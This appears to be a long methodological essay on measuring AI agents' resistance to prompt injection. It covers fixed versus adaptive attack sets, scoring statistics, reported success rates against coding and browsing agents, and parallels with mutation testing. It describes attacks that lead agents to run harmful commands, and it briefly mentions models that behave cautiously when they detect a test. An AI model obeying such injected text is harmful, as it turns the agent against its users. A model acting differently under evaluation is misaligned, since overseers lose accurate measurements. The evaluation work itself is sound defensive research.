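In January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) made an early case for adaptive tests in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Human testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute used AgentDojo to test the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed new attacks on some of the user tasks and tried them on the others. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time.

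The testers measured the 81% success rate on tasks they had not used to develop the attacks, so it cannot come from tailoring the text to those tasks. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments. In a separate test of five malicious goals, trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, an increase that came from repetition rather than better attacks.

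Later results are similar. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack on each of 13 leading models. VeriGrey tested ten malicious skills from a public registry on OpenClaw with three models. In their original form, one of the ten succeeded with each model. After a search of up to 20 runs per skill, between eight and ten succeeded, depending on the model.

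Even a small search can find attacks that get past a defence that blocked every attack in a fixed set. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that PIGuard, a classifier, blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded after such a search. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of up to 50.0% against defences that had done well on fixed attacks. Its fixed and adaptive results are harder to compare, because the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones covered only 40, chosen for being vulnerable.

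These comparisons often give the search many more attempts than the fixed attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by giving the same attacking model equal numbers of queries, either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each result. The model succeeded more often with the sequence, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

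Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker, GPT-Red, at OpenAI. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's message. But OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the 0.05% measures resistance to an attacker the model was trained against. A search, like a fixed test set, loses some of its value as a test once developers train against it.

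Adaptation doesn't always help the attacker. SecurityWeek reports that adapting attacks raised their success rate in 16 of 24 cases against defences for Gemini 2.0. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules outside the model. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind reached 2.6%. They used a small model and one hand-written template, so a proper search might find a stronger attack. But rewording a text cannot change which calls such rules permit, so a fixed set of variants may be less misleading for this kind of defence.

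### What a fixed set does better

With a fixed set of variants, another laboratory can repeat the same attacks years later, although the agent will still vary between runs. Repeating a search produces different variants, even with the same random seed, because each step depends on how the agent reacted. If the attacking model is a commercial service, its provider may also change or withdraw it.

This matters most when a developer wants to know whether a new release has lost a defence, which requires comparing it with the old one variant by variant. Two separate searches produce few variants in common. If the first reaches 40% of the goals and the second 46%, the new release may be weaker, or the second search may have found more effective variants by chance.

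Fixed variants also make it easier to tell what caused a failure, because a tester can build them to differ in only one property. A search changes whatever seems to help, so a variant it finds may differ from its seed in wording, framing and length at once.

Adaptive searches can also require many more calls to the target. AutoPI's broad search made 305,400, whereas trying the fixed template once on each pair takes 949. Zhang and colleagues halved their budget for Gemini CLI because coding agents are expensive to run.

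### Using a frozen set and a search together

A tester can compare agents on a frozen set of variants and use a search to keep the set from going out of date. The set has a version number, and the tester runs every agent release on the same variants the same number of times. The search has a fixed budget, attacking model and stopping rule, and it looks for attacks that the set lacks. The tester adds any it finds to the next version of the set.

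Parts of this cycle already exist. Google says it catalogues newly discovered attacks on its Workspace products to build defences against them. For measurement, each attack the search finds needs more checking before it enters the set. The tester confirms it in fresh runs, checks that it still has the original malicious goal, removes duplicates, and tries it on tasks the search did not use.

Adding the attacks that a search finds to the test set lowers the score of an unchanged agent. Suppose an agent withstands 180 of the 200 variants in version 1 of the set, or 90%. The search finds 20 new attacks that reliably succeed against it, so it withstands 180 of the 220 variants in version 2, or 82%. The agent's next release withstands 195 of the 220, or 89%. Comparing 90% with 89% would suggest that the agent had become worse, although it improved from 82% to 89% on version 2. The tester therefore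 has to run the old release on the new set too.

The choice of agent to search against also biases the set. If all 20 variants were selected because agent A failed them, an equally vulnerable agent B may withstand most of them. For a fair comparison, the tester can search against both agents with the same budget and add the same number of variants from each search. CAISI found that attacks developed against robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse, so variants found against the most resistant agents are likely to stay useful longest.

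A search could also target agent mutants, such as a copy of the agent without its approval step. Each variant that beats this copy but fails against the intact agent would become a regression test for that step.

Some of the attacks the search finds should stay hidden from the agent's developers. Once they have trained the agent on an attack, its resistance to that attack no longer shows how it would handle an unfamiliar one. The published attacks can still reveal whether the agent has lost a defence it once had, and the hidden ones can show whether an improvement extends beyond the attacks the developers have seen.

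## From verdicts to a score

Running a frozen set produces hundreds of verdicts, which the tester then has to turn into a score. There are at least five reasonable ways to do this, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same agent. Each score counts only valid variants, so the tester removes equivalent ones first.

| Score | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Success per run | successful runs / all valid runs |
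| Resistance score | variants the agent withstood / all valid variants |
| Broken seeds | seeds with at least one successful variant / all seeds |
| Worst operator | the highest success rate among the operators |
| Success within k attempts | the chance that at least one of k attempts on a seed succeeds, averaged over the seeds |

If each variant runs once, the attack success rate and the resistance score add up to 100%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) defines its attack resistance rate and attack success rate this way, with scenarios as the unit. With repeated runs, the tester has to decide what counts as withstanding a variant. Suppose a variant succeeds in 5% of runs, and a single success means the agent has failed to withstand it. The agent then has a 95% chance of withstanding the variant in one run but only a 36% chance over 20 runs, so adding runs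 lowers the score of an unchanged agent.

### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents face 40 seeds with 25 variants each, five from each of five operators. Every variant runs once against each agent, and 50 attacks succeed against each. Against agent A, all 25 variants of two seeds succeed and no others do. Against agent B, 26 seeds have one successful variant and 12 have two, and the same operator produced all 50.

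| Score | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success per run | 5% | 5% |
| Resistance score | 95% | 95% |
| Broken seeds | 5% (2 of 40) | 95% (38 of 40) |
| Worst operator | 5% | 25% |
| Success within five attempts | 5% | 24% |

Agent A has two serious weaknesses that appear however the attack is worded. Agent B withstands most versions of every attack, but an attacker who keeps varying the text can reach almost any goal. The last row assumes that the attacker picks five of a seed's 25 variants at random. If c of a seed's n variants succeed, the chance that k randomly picked variants include at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For agent B, this gives 20% for a seed with one successful variant and 37% for a seed with two.

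To find the worst operator, a tester needs a separate success rate for each one, ideally on the same seeds. Rashidi did this for each position of the planted text, using the same 20 tasks each time. In the comparison of four framings, the average success rate was 54%, but the worst framing succeeded 75% of the time. However, the highest of several measured rates tends to overestimate that operator's true rate. If ten operators all have a true success rate of 10% and each gets 20 runs, there is a 76% chance that at least one succeeds in at least 20% of its runs. A tester can correct for this by measuring the apparent worst operator again on fresh runs.

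Counting broken seeds magnifies mistakes in the verdict. If a judge wrongly reports success in 1% of failed attacks, a seed with 25 harmlessly failed variants has a 22% chance of counting as broken. Mistakes can also distort a comparison of average rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation between the true success rate α and the rate a tester should expect to observe:

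**expected observed rate = α × true-positive rate + (1 − α) × false-positive rate**

The true-positive rate is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels successful, and the false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it labels successful. In one paper's example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. A tester therefore needs to check the judge separately on each agent.

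### Why 1,000 runs can count as 77

Variants of one seed share a malicious goal and often much of their text, so if one succeeds, the others are more likely to succeed too. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if outcomes within a seed are no more alike than outcomes from different seeds, and 1 if all variants of a seed have the same outcome. With m variants per seed, correlation multiplies the variance of the overall success rate by the design effect:

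**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

With 25 variants per seed and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13. The 1,000 runs carry about as much information as 1,000/13 ≈ 77 independent ones. For an observed success rate of 5%, the 95% confidence interval widens from about 4–6% to about 2–12%. Agent A is the extreme case, with a correlation of 1, so its 1,000 runs carry only as much information as 40 independent ones.

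A correlation of 0.5 is plausible, though the closest measurements come from repeated runs of the same task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran two models with web search 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. Variants differ more than exact repeats, so their correlation may be lower. A tester can estimate it from the campaign's results.

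Adding seeds is usually better than adding variants. With the same correlation of 0.5, 200 seeds with five variants each have a design effect of 3, so 1,000 runs provide as much information as about 333 independent runs. Mustahsan and colleagues likewise favor adding tasks over adding repeats, but their confidence interval formula treats all runs as independent, which can make the intervals too narrow. Repeats are still needed to tell whether a particular attack has become more effective. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success rate on one scenario takes about 100 runs.

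If the correlation varies between seeds, a tester can use clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for related questions. This method compares every pair of results within a group and increases the standard error if they tend to deviate from the average in the same direction. The clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on another reading test. The Python library *evalci* (2026) automates the calculation.

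In a coding campaign, results can be grouped by repository as well as by seed, which CIPR's published intervals don't account for. Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. If two agents' results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance of the difference.

### When every attack fails

The earlier bound of 26% for ten failed attacks comes from a general formula. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at the 95% level:

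**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n**

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports zero counts this way, giving an upper limit of 13.9% for no events in 20 components and 5.4% for none in 54. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, which gives an upper limit of 2.3%. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 trials without a failure.

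Correlation between runs makes the bound much weaker. No successes in 1,000 independent runs would give an upper bound of 0.3%. If the runs come from 40 seeds and all variants of a seed behave alike, the bound is 7.2%. Because every outcome is the same, the tester cannot estimate the correlation from these results and has to use an estimate from an agent that failed some of the attacks. Kaur describes a further problem with models that can tell they are being tested. If such a model adopts the same cautious policy for the whole test, extra runs reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere.

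The strength of a clean result also depends on how well the attacks separate vulnerable agents from resistant ones. Kaur uses invented rates to show that an attack with a high success rate isn't necessarily a good test. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against vulnerable agents and 10% of the time against resistant ones, a single failure is nine times as likely with a resistant agent as with a vulnerable one. If it instead succeeds 85% of the time against resistant agents, even five failures are only 7.6 times as likely with a resistant agent. Similarly, an attack set must be able to detect weakened agents before its failure against the intact agent is strong evidence of resistance.

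Even many failed attacks may not be representative of future ones. Willison (2026) discusses an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.05%, but the next attacker may know a technique that none of the earlier ones tried. Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

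### One attempt or a hundred

If attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a 2% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give the earlier figure of 87%. An attacker who can open 100 issues is therefore much more likely to succeed at least once than the 2% rate suggests.

Chouldechova and colleagues criticise studies that compare success rates based on different numbers of attempts. One study reported 89% for an attack on a chat model and 31% for a rival method, but the 89% came from choosing the best of 392 responses to each prompt, while the 31% came from a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent another study's harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack text. When they repeated each request 50 times at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded, close to the 88% reported for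 that study's best specialised attack. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is approximate.

The formula fails if some seeds are much easier than others, as the earlier figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* adds the rate for ten attempts and names the source as a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan:

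| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate predicted from one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

A simple mixture fits these figures much better. If 63% of the cases have a 7.5% chance of success per attempt and the rest have none, the expected rates are 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures may fit as well, but the figures are hard to reconcile with one success rate for all cases. A tester should therefore calculate the probability of success within k attempts for each seed and average the results, instead of putting the average success rate into the formula.

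Attempts also stop being independent when an attacker learns from failures. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with a fixed injection and then with up to 64 attempts that adapted it. If these attempts had been independent, the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 would have risen from 2.1% to about 73%, but it reached only 30.7%. Against GPT-5.5, it would have risen from 0.5% to about 27%, but it reached 65.2%. Some tasks probably resist every version of an attack, which lowers the success rate, while adaptation makes later attempts stronger, which raises it. The agents' ranking also depends on the number of attempts, since GPT-5.5 was more resistant with one attempt and Sonnet 5 was more resistant with up to 64.

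### Measuring the distance to failure

Instead of counting successful attacks, a tester can measure how much an input has to change before the system fails. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, do this for ordinary requests to write Java programs. Their method has four steps for each request:

1. Replace one or more words with words of similar meaning to create many paraphrases.
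2. Sort the paraphrases by their distance from the original.
3. Generate a program from each paraphrase, starting with the nearest, and compare its behaviour with that of the program generated from the original.
4. Stop at the first paraphrase that produces a program with different behaviour.

That paraphrase is the first-failure point, and the one before it is the last-success point. If paraphrases at distances 0.1 and 0.3 pass and one at 0.4 fails, the last success is at 0.3 and the first failure at 0.4. Paul and colleagues report both averages because text changes in discrete steps, so there may be no paraphrase between the two points. Some paraphrases beyond the first failure may still pass.

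They applied the method to 900 tasks with four models that are now several generations old. On average, changing two or three words was enough to cause a failure, and finding those changes took fewer than 17 queries. A distance measure based on a language model's judgment of meaning separated Gemini Pro 1.0 from the other three models, but counting changed words separated none of them. Some substitutions also changed the task. One replaced "character", meaning a letter in a text, with "protagonist", and a model that writes a different program in response has not necessarily made a mistake.

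The method measures sensitivity to ordinary wording, but a tester could adapt it to poisoned context by starting with an attack that the agent withstands and editing it until it succeeds. A greater distance between the original and edited texts would then mean greater resistance. However, text distance is a poor measure of how much an attack has changed. Changing one character in an address can send a file to a different person, while a complete rewrite can leave the attack the same. Moving identical text from a README to an error message gives a distance of zero, even though the agent reads it in a different place.

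Counting operators is easier to interpret. In VATS, GPT-5.5 withstood the seed but complied when Patel and Pai moved the instruction to the middle of the error message, so its distance to failure was one operator. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already complied with the seed, so its distance was zero. The two production coding tools withstood every message, so the test shows only that their distance is greater than any tried. Leaving out such results or assigning them an arbitrary distance would distort the average. A better summary would be the share of seeds the agent still withstands after one change, two changes and so on.

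This measure also has problems. One operator may be much harder for an attacker to apply than another. Resistance also does not have to fall steadily with distance, since Day and colleagues' README attack became weaker after either of two changes but stronger after both. Agents' behavior can also vary randomly between runs, so each distance needs several runs, or a single unlucky one could end the search too early.

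### Weighting by exposure

How much of a system a fault changes can matter less than how much use passes through the changed part. In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, the traffic through a fault predicted its effects better than the fraction of the component that the fault altered. For coding agents, a comparable approach is to weight each carrier by how often an agent reads it in real work:

**weighted success rate = Σ w_c × p_c**

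Here w_c is the share of outside material that reaches the agent through carrier c, and p_c is the success rate of attacks delivered through that carrier. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in READMEs and 20% of the time in issues. The unweighted average is 11%. For a developer whose agent gets 90% of its outside material from READMEs and 10% from issues, the weighted rate is 3.8%. For a maintainer whose agent sorts bug reports and gets 10% from READMEs and 90% from issues, it is 18.2%.

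A company could take these weights from its own logs, but attackers do not choose carriers in proportion to ordinary use. An attacker who knows that issues work best will use issues. Weighted rates therefore suit indiscriminate attacks, while the rate for the worst carrier is a better guide to targeted ones. The expected number of successful attacks also depends on how many agents are exposed. Anthropic points out in a September 2026 system card that an attacker can send one poisoned email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.5%, the attacker can expect five successes. But if all the agents run the same model, they may fail together, so the number could be far higher or zero.

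Weighting attacks by the harm they cause can also change the score. In *BrowseSafe++*, adaptive attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded for 40.6% of goals that involved only changing its answer, but for 7.9% of goals that involved changing something in an application. The combined rate of 30.7% is therefore a poor guide for someone worried mainly about deleted files or leaked passwords.

Combining many kinds of security into one score can hide how well an agent resists poisoned context. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, a draft for the internet standards body IETF, propose a weighted average of four dimensions. In their two examples, OpenClaw scored 66.7 on indirect injection but 15.5 overall, while another agent, Hermes, scored 0 on indirect injection but 57.3 overall. Hermes scored 100 on malicious skills, where OpenClaw scored 0. The examples used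 different tests and slightly different weights, so they can't be used to rank the two agents, but they show why a buyer concerned about poisoned context needs the separate results.

### When the score becomes a target

Once customers compare agents by a published score, developers have a reason to train for it. Such training can make an agent safer, and Willison credits it with making attacks on leading models much harder. But agent B in the earlier example could go from a 5% attack success rate to zero just by recognising the style of one operator, even if another operator would work just as well.

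*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern consistent with this explanation. Well-known disguises such as encodings and role-play succeeded at most 0.2% of the time against two Anthropic models, across about 50,000 attempts on each. Almost all the confirmed successes came from attacks that adapted to refusals. The study tested harmful requests made directly by users and does not establish that training on familiar attacks caused the difference.

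Keeping some variants secret helps only if they differ enough from the published ones. If a tester publishes 20 variants of each seed and hides the other five, a model trained on the 20 may do well on the hidden five because they resemble those 20. Holding back whole seeds and operators is a harder test.

### What a published score should state

Han and colleagues recommend publishing the target, environment, boundaries and constraints of an evaluation along with its score. For poisoned context, a reader needs at least the following:

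- The exact model, harness, permissions and safeguards. Anthropic's system card, for example, explains that a blocked request may go to an older model, so the result describes both models and the filter.
- The version of the attack set, its tasks, carriers and operators, and the numbers of seeds and valid variants, including how many variants the tester excluded or could not resolve.
- The rule for a successful attack, and the judge's error rates on this agent if a model applied the rule.
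- The delivery rate, the runs per variant, the attempts allowed per seed, and whether later attempts used feedback.
- The average success rate with an interval that allows for related variants, the share of broken seeds, and the worst operator.
- The alert and task-completion rates, and the results of clean runs.
- Any weights, and whether the developers had access to the attacks during training.

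For agent A, the central result could read: "Of 1,000 valid variants, each run once, 50 succeeded (5%; 95% interval 1–17%, treating each seed as one observation). Two of 40 seeds broke, and every operator had a 5% success rate."

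## Do artificial faults stand in for real ones in software testing?

A resistance score measures how an agent handled one set of attacks, but most readers want to know how it will handle others. Mutation scores have the same problem, because developers want tests that catch real bugs rather than mutants. Researchers have compared mutants with real bugs since the 1990s, and their results conflict, partly because they measured different things.

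### Equal averages on one program

In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) compared mutants with 38 real faults in Space, a program of about 5,900 lines from the European Space Agency. They drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests from a large pool. On average, a suite killed 75% of the mutants and detected 77% of the real faults.

They did the same for seven small programs with faults that other researchers had planted by hand. The average share of mutants killed was 6 to 34 percentage points higher than the share of planted faults detected. The planted faults were unusually hard to find, because the researchers who planted them had discarded every fault that at least 350 of their tests detected. On average, 14% of the tests detected a given real fault in Space, while 3.5% detected a given planted fault.

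Andrews and colleagues conclude that mutants are a good substitute for real faults and that hand-planted faults make tests look worse than they are. But only one of their programs had real faults. Equal averages also show only that the mutants were about as hard to detect as the real faults, not that test suites that kill more mutants find more real faults. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) reports that Namin and Kakarla later studied the same program and faults and found only a weak correlation.

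### Real faults that no mutant imitates

For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs. For each fault, they took a test suite that missed it and added a developer's test that exposed it. If the new test also killed a mutant that the old suite had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to that mutant.

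| Result | Faults | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coupled to at least one mutant | 262 | 73% |
| Needs a stronger version of an existing operator | 25 | 7% |
| Needs a new operator | 7 | 2% |
| No suitable operator | 63 | 18% |

Just and colleagues round the last figure down to 17%. In 37 of those 63 cases, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, and the fix was to change or rewrite it. Seven faults were code that should not have been there. A mutation tool can delete a statement, but it can't predict which unnecessary statement a programmer might add. In another case, a program multiplied two numbers to check whether either was zero, although a computer can also return zero when the product is outside the range it can store.

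Even for coupled faults, the link was weak. When the added test ran no new code, it killed only two more mutants on average, and in 40% of cases it killed no additional ones. With roughly 640 mutants per fault, two more kills raise the mutation score by about 0.3 percentage points, so a test suite can gain the ability to catch a real fault with almost no change in its score.

Just and colleagues also generated about 35,000 test suites automatically. The correlation between a suite's mutation score and whether it found the fault was usually moderate or strong. In a further comparison, they controlled for how much of the code each suite ran but not for the number of tests.

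### How suite size can create a correlation

Suppose 200 test suites for one program contain either 10 or 50 tests each, with these invented results:

| Tests in the suite | Mutation score | Suites | Suites that find the bug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40% | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| 10 | 50% | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| 50 | 80% | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| 50 | 90% | 50 | 40 (80%) |

Across all 200 suites, the correlation between the mutation score and finding the bug is 0.58, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Among suites of the same size, the correlation is zero. Larger suites kill more mutants and find the bug more often because they contain more tests. Raising the score of a 50-test suite from 80% to 90% by swapping some tests for others would not make the suite more likely to find the bug.

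Papadakis and colleagues looked for this effect in 231 of the Java faults and 68 faults from four C programs. For each fault, they drew 10,000 suites of random sizes, then 10,000 more at each of several fixed sizes. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the sizes varied, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 when the size was fixed.

They also ranked test suites of equal size by mutation score and compared the top tenth with all suites of that size. The top tenth were significantly better at detecting 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. Where detection improved, it rose by an average of 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C.

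A useful improvement can produce only a weak correlation. Suppose suites of a given size find a bug 30% of the time, and the top tenth find it 41% of the time. The correlation between being in the top tenth and finding the bug is only 0.08, because most of the suites that find it are outside the top tenth.

The improvement also seems to come mainly at high mutation scores. Papadakis and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chekam and colleagues that covered 61 real faults in four C projects and accounted for test suite size. It found a strong connection between mutation score and fault detection only at higher scores, so raising a low score to a moderate one may do little to improve fault detection. The two studies are not independent, because Papadakis and colleagues reused Chekam's C test suites.

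The correlations are weak partly because few mutants behave like the bug in question. Papadakis and colleagues measured how closely a mutant resembles a fault by comparing which tests detect each of them:

**similarity = tests that detect both / √(tests that detect the mutant × tests that detect the fault)**

A similarity of 1 means that the same tests detect both the mutant and the fault. Half of the faults had at least one mutant with a similarity of 0.9 or more, but only about 1% of all mutants had a similarity above 0.5, and the mutation score counts all mutants equally.

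Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that test suite size is not a confounding variable. They reason that developers write tests to meet a goal, so a suite with a high score will normally be large, and they consider it unrealistic to compare random suites of a fixed size. But they still want researchers to account for size. In their own data, suites built to kill every mutant found more faults than suites built to run all the code, but were also much larger, so without a further comparison nobody could tell how much of the advantage came from the extra tests.

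### Faults that escape into use

Fault injection requires stricter realism because engineers use it to see how a finished system copes with the bugs still in it. An injected fault should therefore resemble one that escaped testing and review. A fault that ordinary tests would catch is a poor model of those bugs, even if it looks like a programmer's mistake.

De Rosa and colleagues compared rule-based and model-written faults in OpenStack. They warn, citing a 2013 paper by Natella and colleagues, that arbitrary code changes can lead to misleading conclusions. They add that a fault's realism depends on its location and what triggers it, as well as on the change to the code.

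Their experiment shows that this standard is hard to meet, even by training a model on real bugs. They trained both language models on 5,007 bugs that had escaped into released Python software, but the models' faults crashed the virtual-machine service more often than the rule-based ones did, typically as it started up. Anyone who ran the service would notice such a bug immediately, so it would be unlikely to escape into a release.

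Model-written faults do better when compared with bugs in general. In *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, Wang and colleagues created mutants for 851 real Java bugs. They counted a bug as represented by a tool if a test that exposes the bug also killed at least one of the tool's mutants. The last column of the table applies a stricter standard and gives the share of mutants that fail exactly the tests that expose the bug.

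| Tool | Bugs represented | Mutants that fail exactly the bug's tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIT (rules) | 40.1% | 10.1% |
| Major (rules) | 66.9% | 9.6% |
| BugFarm (GPT-4o) | 58.6% | 8.4% |
| LLMorpheus (GPT-4o) | 68.5% | 9.3% |
| Wang and colleagues' own prompt (GPT-4o) | 89.9% | 6.8% |

With the best prompt, GPT-4o's mutants represented many more bugs than the rule-based ones did. The lead was just as clear on 246 bugs that postdate GPT-4o's training data (208 represented, compared with 138 for Major), so memorisation does not explain it. But using a language model was not enough, since BugFarm, which also uses one, did worse than Major. The looser standard is also easy to meet, because a mutant that breaks the whole program fails the bug's tests along with all the others. By the stricter standard, the GPT-4o mutants were no more realistic than the rule-based ones.

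### Mistakes and attacks

The real faults in these studies were accidents, made by programmers who were trying to write correct programs. The competent programmer hypothesis depends on that intent. If a program is nearly right, small changes to the code have a good chance of resembling its faults. An attacker who plants text in a README intends it to do harm, and nothing keeps a successful attack close to the seeds in a tester's collection, so the hypothesis has no direct counterpart for these attacks.

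Attackers also react to defences. Suppose a tester's operators cover 82% of known attacks, and developers train an agent until it withstands all of those but none of the rest. If new attacks arrive in the same proportions, 18% will succeed. Assuming stable proportions is reasonable for bugs, because programmers don't choose wrong algorithms more often just because mutation tools can't imitate them. But an attacker who discovers which attacks still work can use only those, so the success rate could reach 100%.

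Even in ordinary software, aiming faults at the gaps in a test suite makes a large difference. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to add a subtle bug to short Python functions. In one condition, the models also saw each function's existing tests and had to write a bug that would pass them. A much larger hidden suite then checked whether each change that passed the existing tests was a real bug. The table shows the share of attempts that passed the existing tests and failed at least one hidden test.

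| Source of the bug | HumanEval functions | MBPP functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model that saw the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Language model that did not see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The bugs written to pass the tests were about as subtle as the others, failing a similar share of the hidden tests. They passed the existing tests by targeting cases those tests did not check. The existing tests were sparse, averaging about eight per function on HumanEval and three on MBPP, so a more thorough suite would probably have left fewer cases unchecked. Still, a developer who judged these suites by untargeted bugs would greatly overestimate how well they catch bugs written by someone who has read the tests.

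The coupling effect is also doubtful for attacks. In Day and colleagues' experiment with READMEs, an agent resisted each of two changes fairly well on its own but was more vulnerable when they were combined.

Attackers can use only the carriers they can write to, and their text has to work on the model. Many probably copy attacks that have worked before. A tester could replace the competent programmer hypothesis with the assumption that most new attacks can be made by applying a few mutation operators to a known one, and check that assumption against attacks that appear after the test set is complete. But the assumption would probably describe casual attackers better than determined ones.

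The analogy works better for agent mutants, because a developer who accidentally removes an approval check while trying to build a safe agent has made an ordinary programming mistake. The evidence from software testing is therefore more relevant to whether an attack set would reveal a lost defence than to whether an agent would withstand a new attack.

### Applying the same checks to attack sets

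A larger attack set is also more likely to expose a particular weakness. If each variant independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, a set of 50 has a 64% chance and a set of 200 has a 98% chance. To compare two ways of generating variants, a tester can repeatedly draw 50 from each set and run them the same number of times against the same agents. Testers also need to control for set size before treating an attack set's mutation score as a predictor of how many real weaknesses it finds.

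Just and colleagues' test for coupling also has a direct equivalent. Suppose a real attack exploited a weakness that the tester's set of attacks had missed, and the developer has since fixed that weakness. The tester adds the real attack to the set and checks whether the set now detects an agent mutant it previously missed. If it does, at least one mutant represents that kind of weakness.

For context variants, the similarity formula can use agents in place of tests. If a real attack succeeds against four agents and a generated variant succeeds against two of those and two others, their similarity is 2/√(4 × 4) = 0.5. A tester can compare each real attack with every variant this way and see whether any variant is highly similar. With only a few agents, some high similarities will be due to chance.

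Testers should report the real attacks that no variant resembles, as Just and colleagues listed and explained the faults that no mutant represented. Imitating some of these attacks will require only a stronger operator, while others may have no suitable operator. Buyers need to know about these gaps to interpret the score, but a detailed list would also help attackers. A tester could publish the number of these attacks and a general description, and give the details only to the agent's developers.

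## Do scores carry over to products, other agents and real attacks?

A tester measures resistance on one version of an agent, in a container, with attacks they chose. Someone deciding whether to use the agent wants to know how a finished product, which may run a different model, will handle attacks written by other people. There is less evidence that scores carry over to conditions closer to real use.

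### From the model to the product

Patel and Pai's poisoned error messages often worked on bare models but never on the two production coding tools they tried. In a larger comparison, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025, *QueryIPI*) built simulated copies of five coding tools (Cursor, Copilot, Cline, Trae and Windsurf) from the products' leaked prompts and tool definitions, and ran all five on Claude Sonnet 4. They put the attack in the description of a malicious tool, aiming to make the agent run a harmful command whatever the user had asked for.

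An automatic search refined the descriptions against the simulated copies. Xie and colleagues then tried the refined descriptions on the real products and, for comparison, also tried hand-written ones adapted from earlier work.

| Attack | Five copies, average | Five products, average | Copilot, copy | Copilot, product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refined by search | 87% | 50% | 85% | 41% |
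| Hand-written | 50% | 2% | 78% | 1% |

The simulation overstated the success rates of both kinds of attack. On the real Copilot, the rate was less than half lower for the refined attacks but almost entirely gone for the hand-written ones, so a tester can't estimate a product's rate by applying a fixed discount to the simulated rate. The two kinds looked about equally dangerous in simulation, but the refined attacks succeeded 41 times as often as the hand-written ones on the real Copilot.

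The tools also ranked differently. Cline's copy was the most vulnerable of the five, at 95%, but among the real tools, the refined attacks worked best on Trae (72%) and Cursor (63%) and averaged 38% on Cline and Windsurf.

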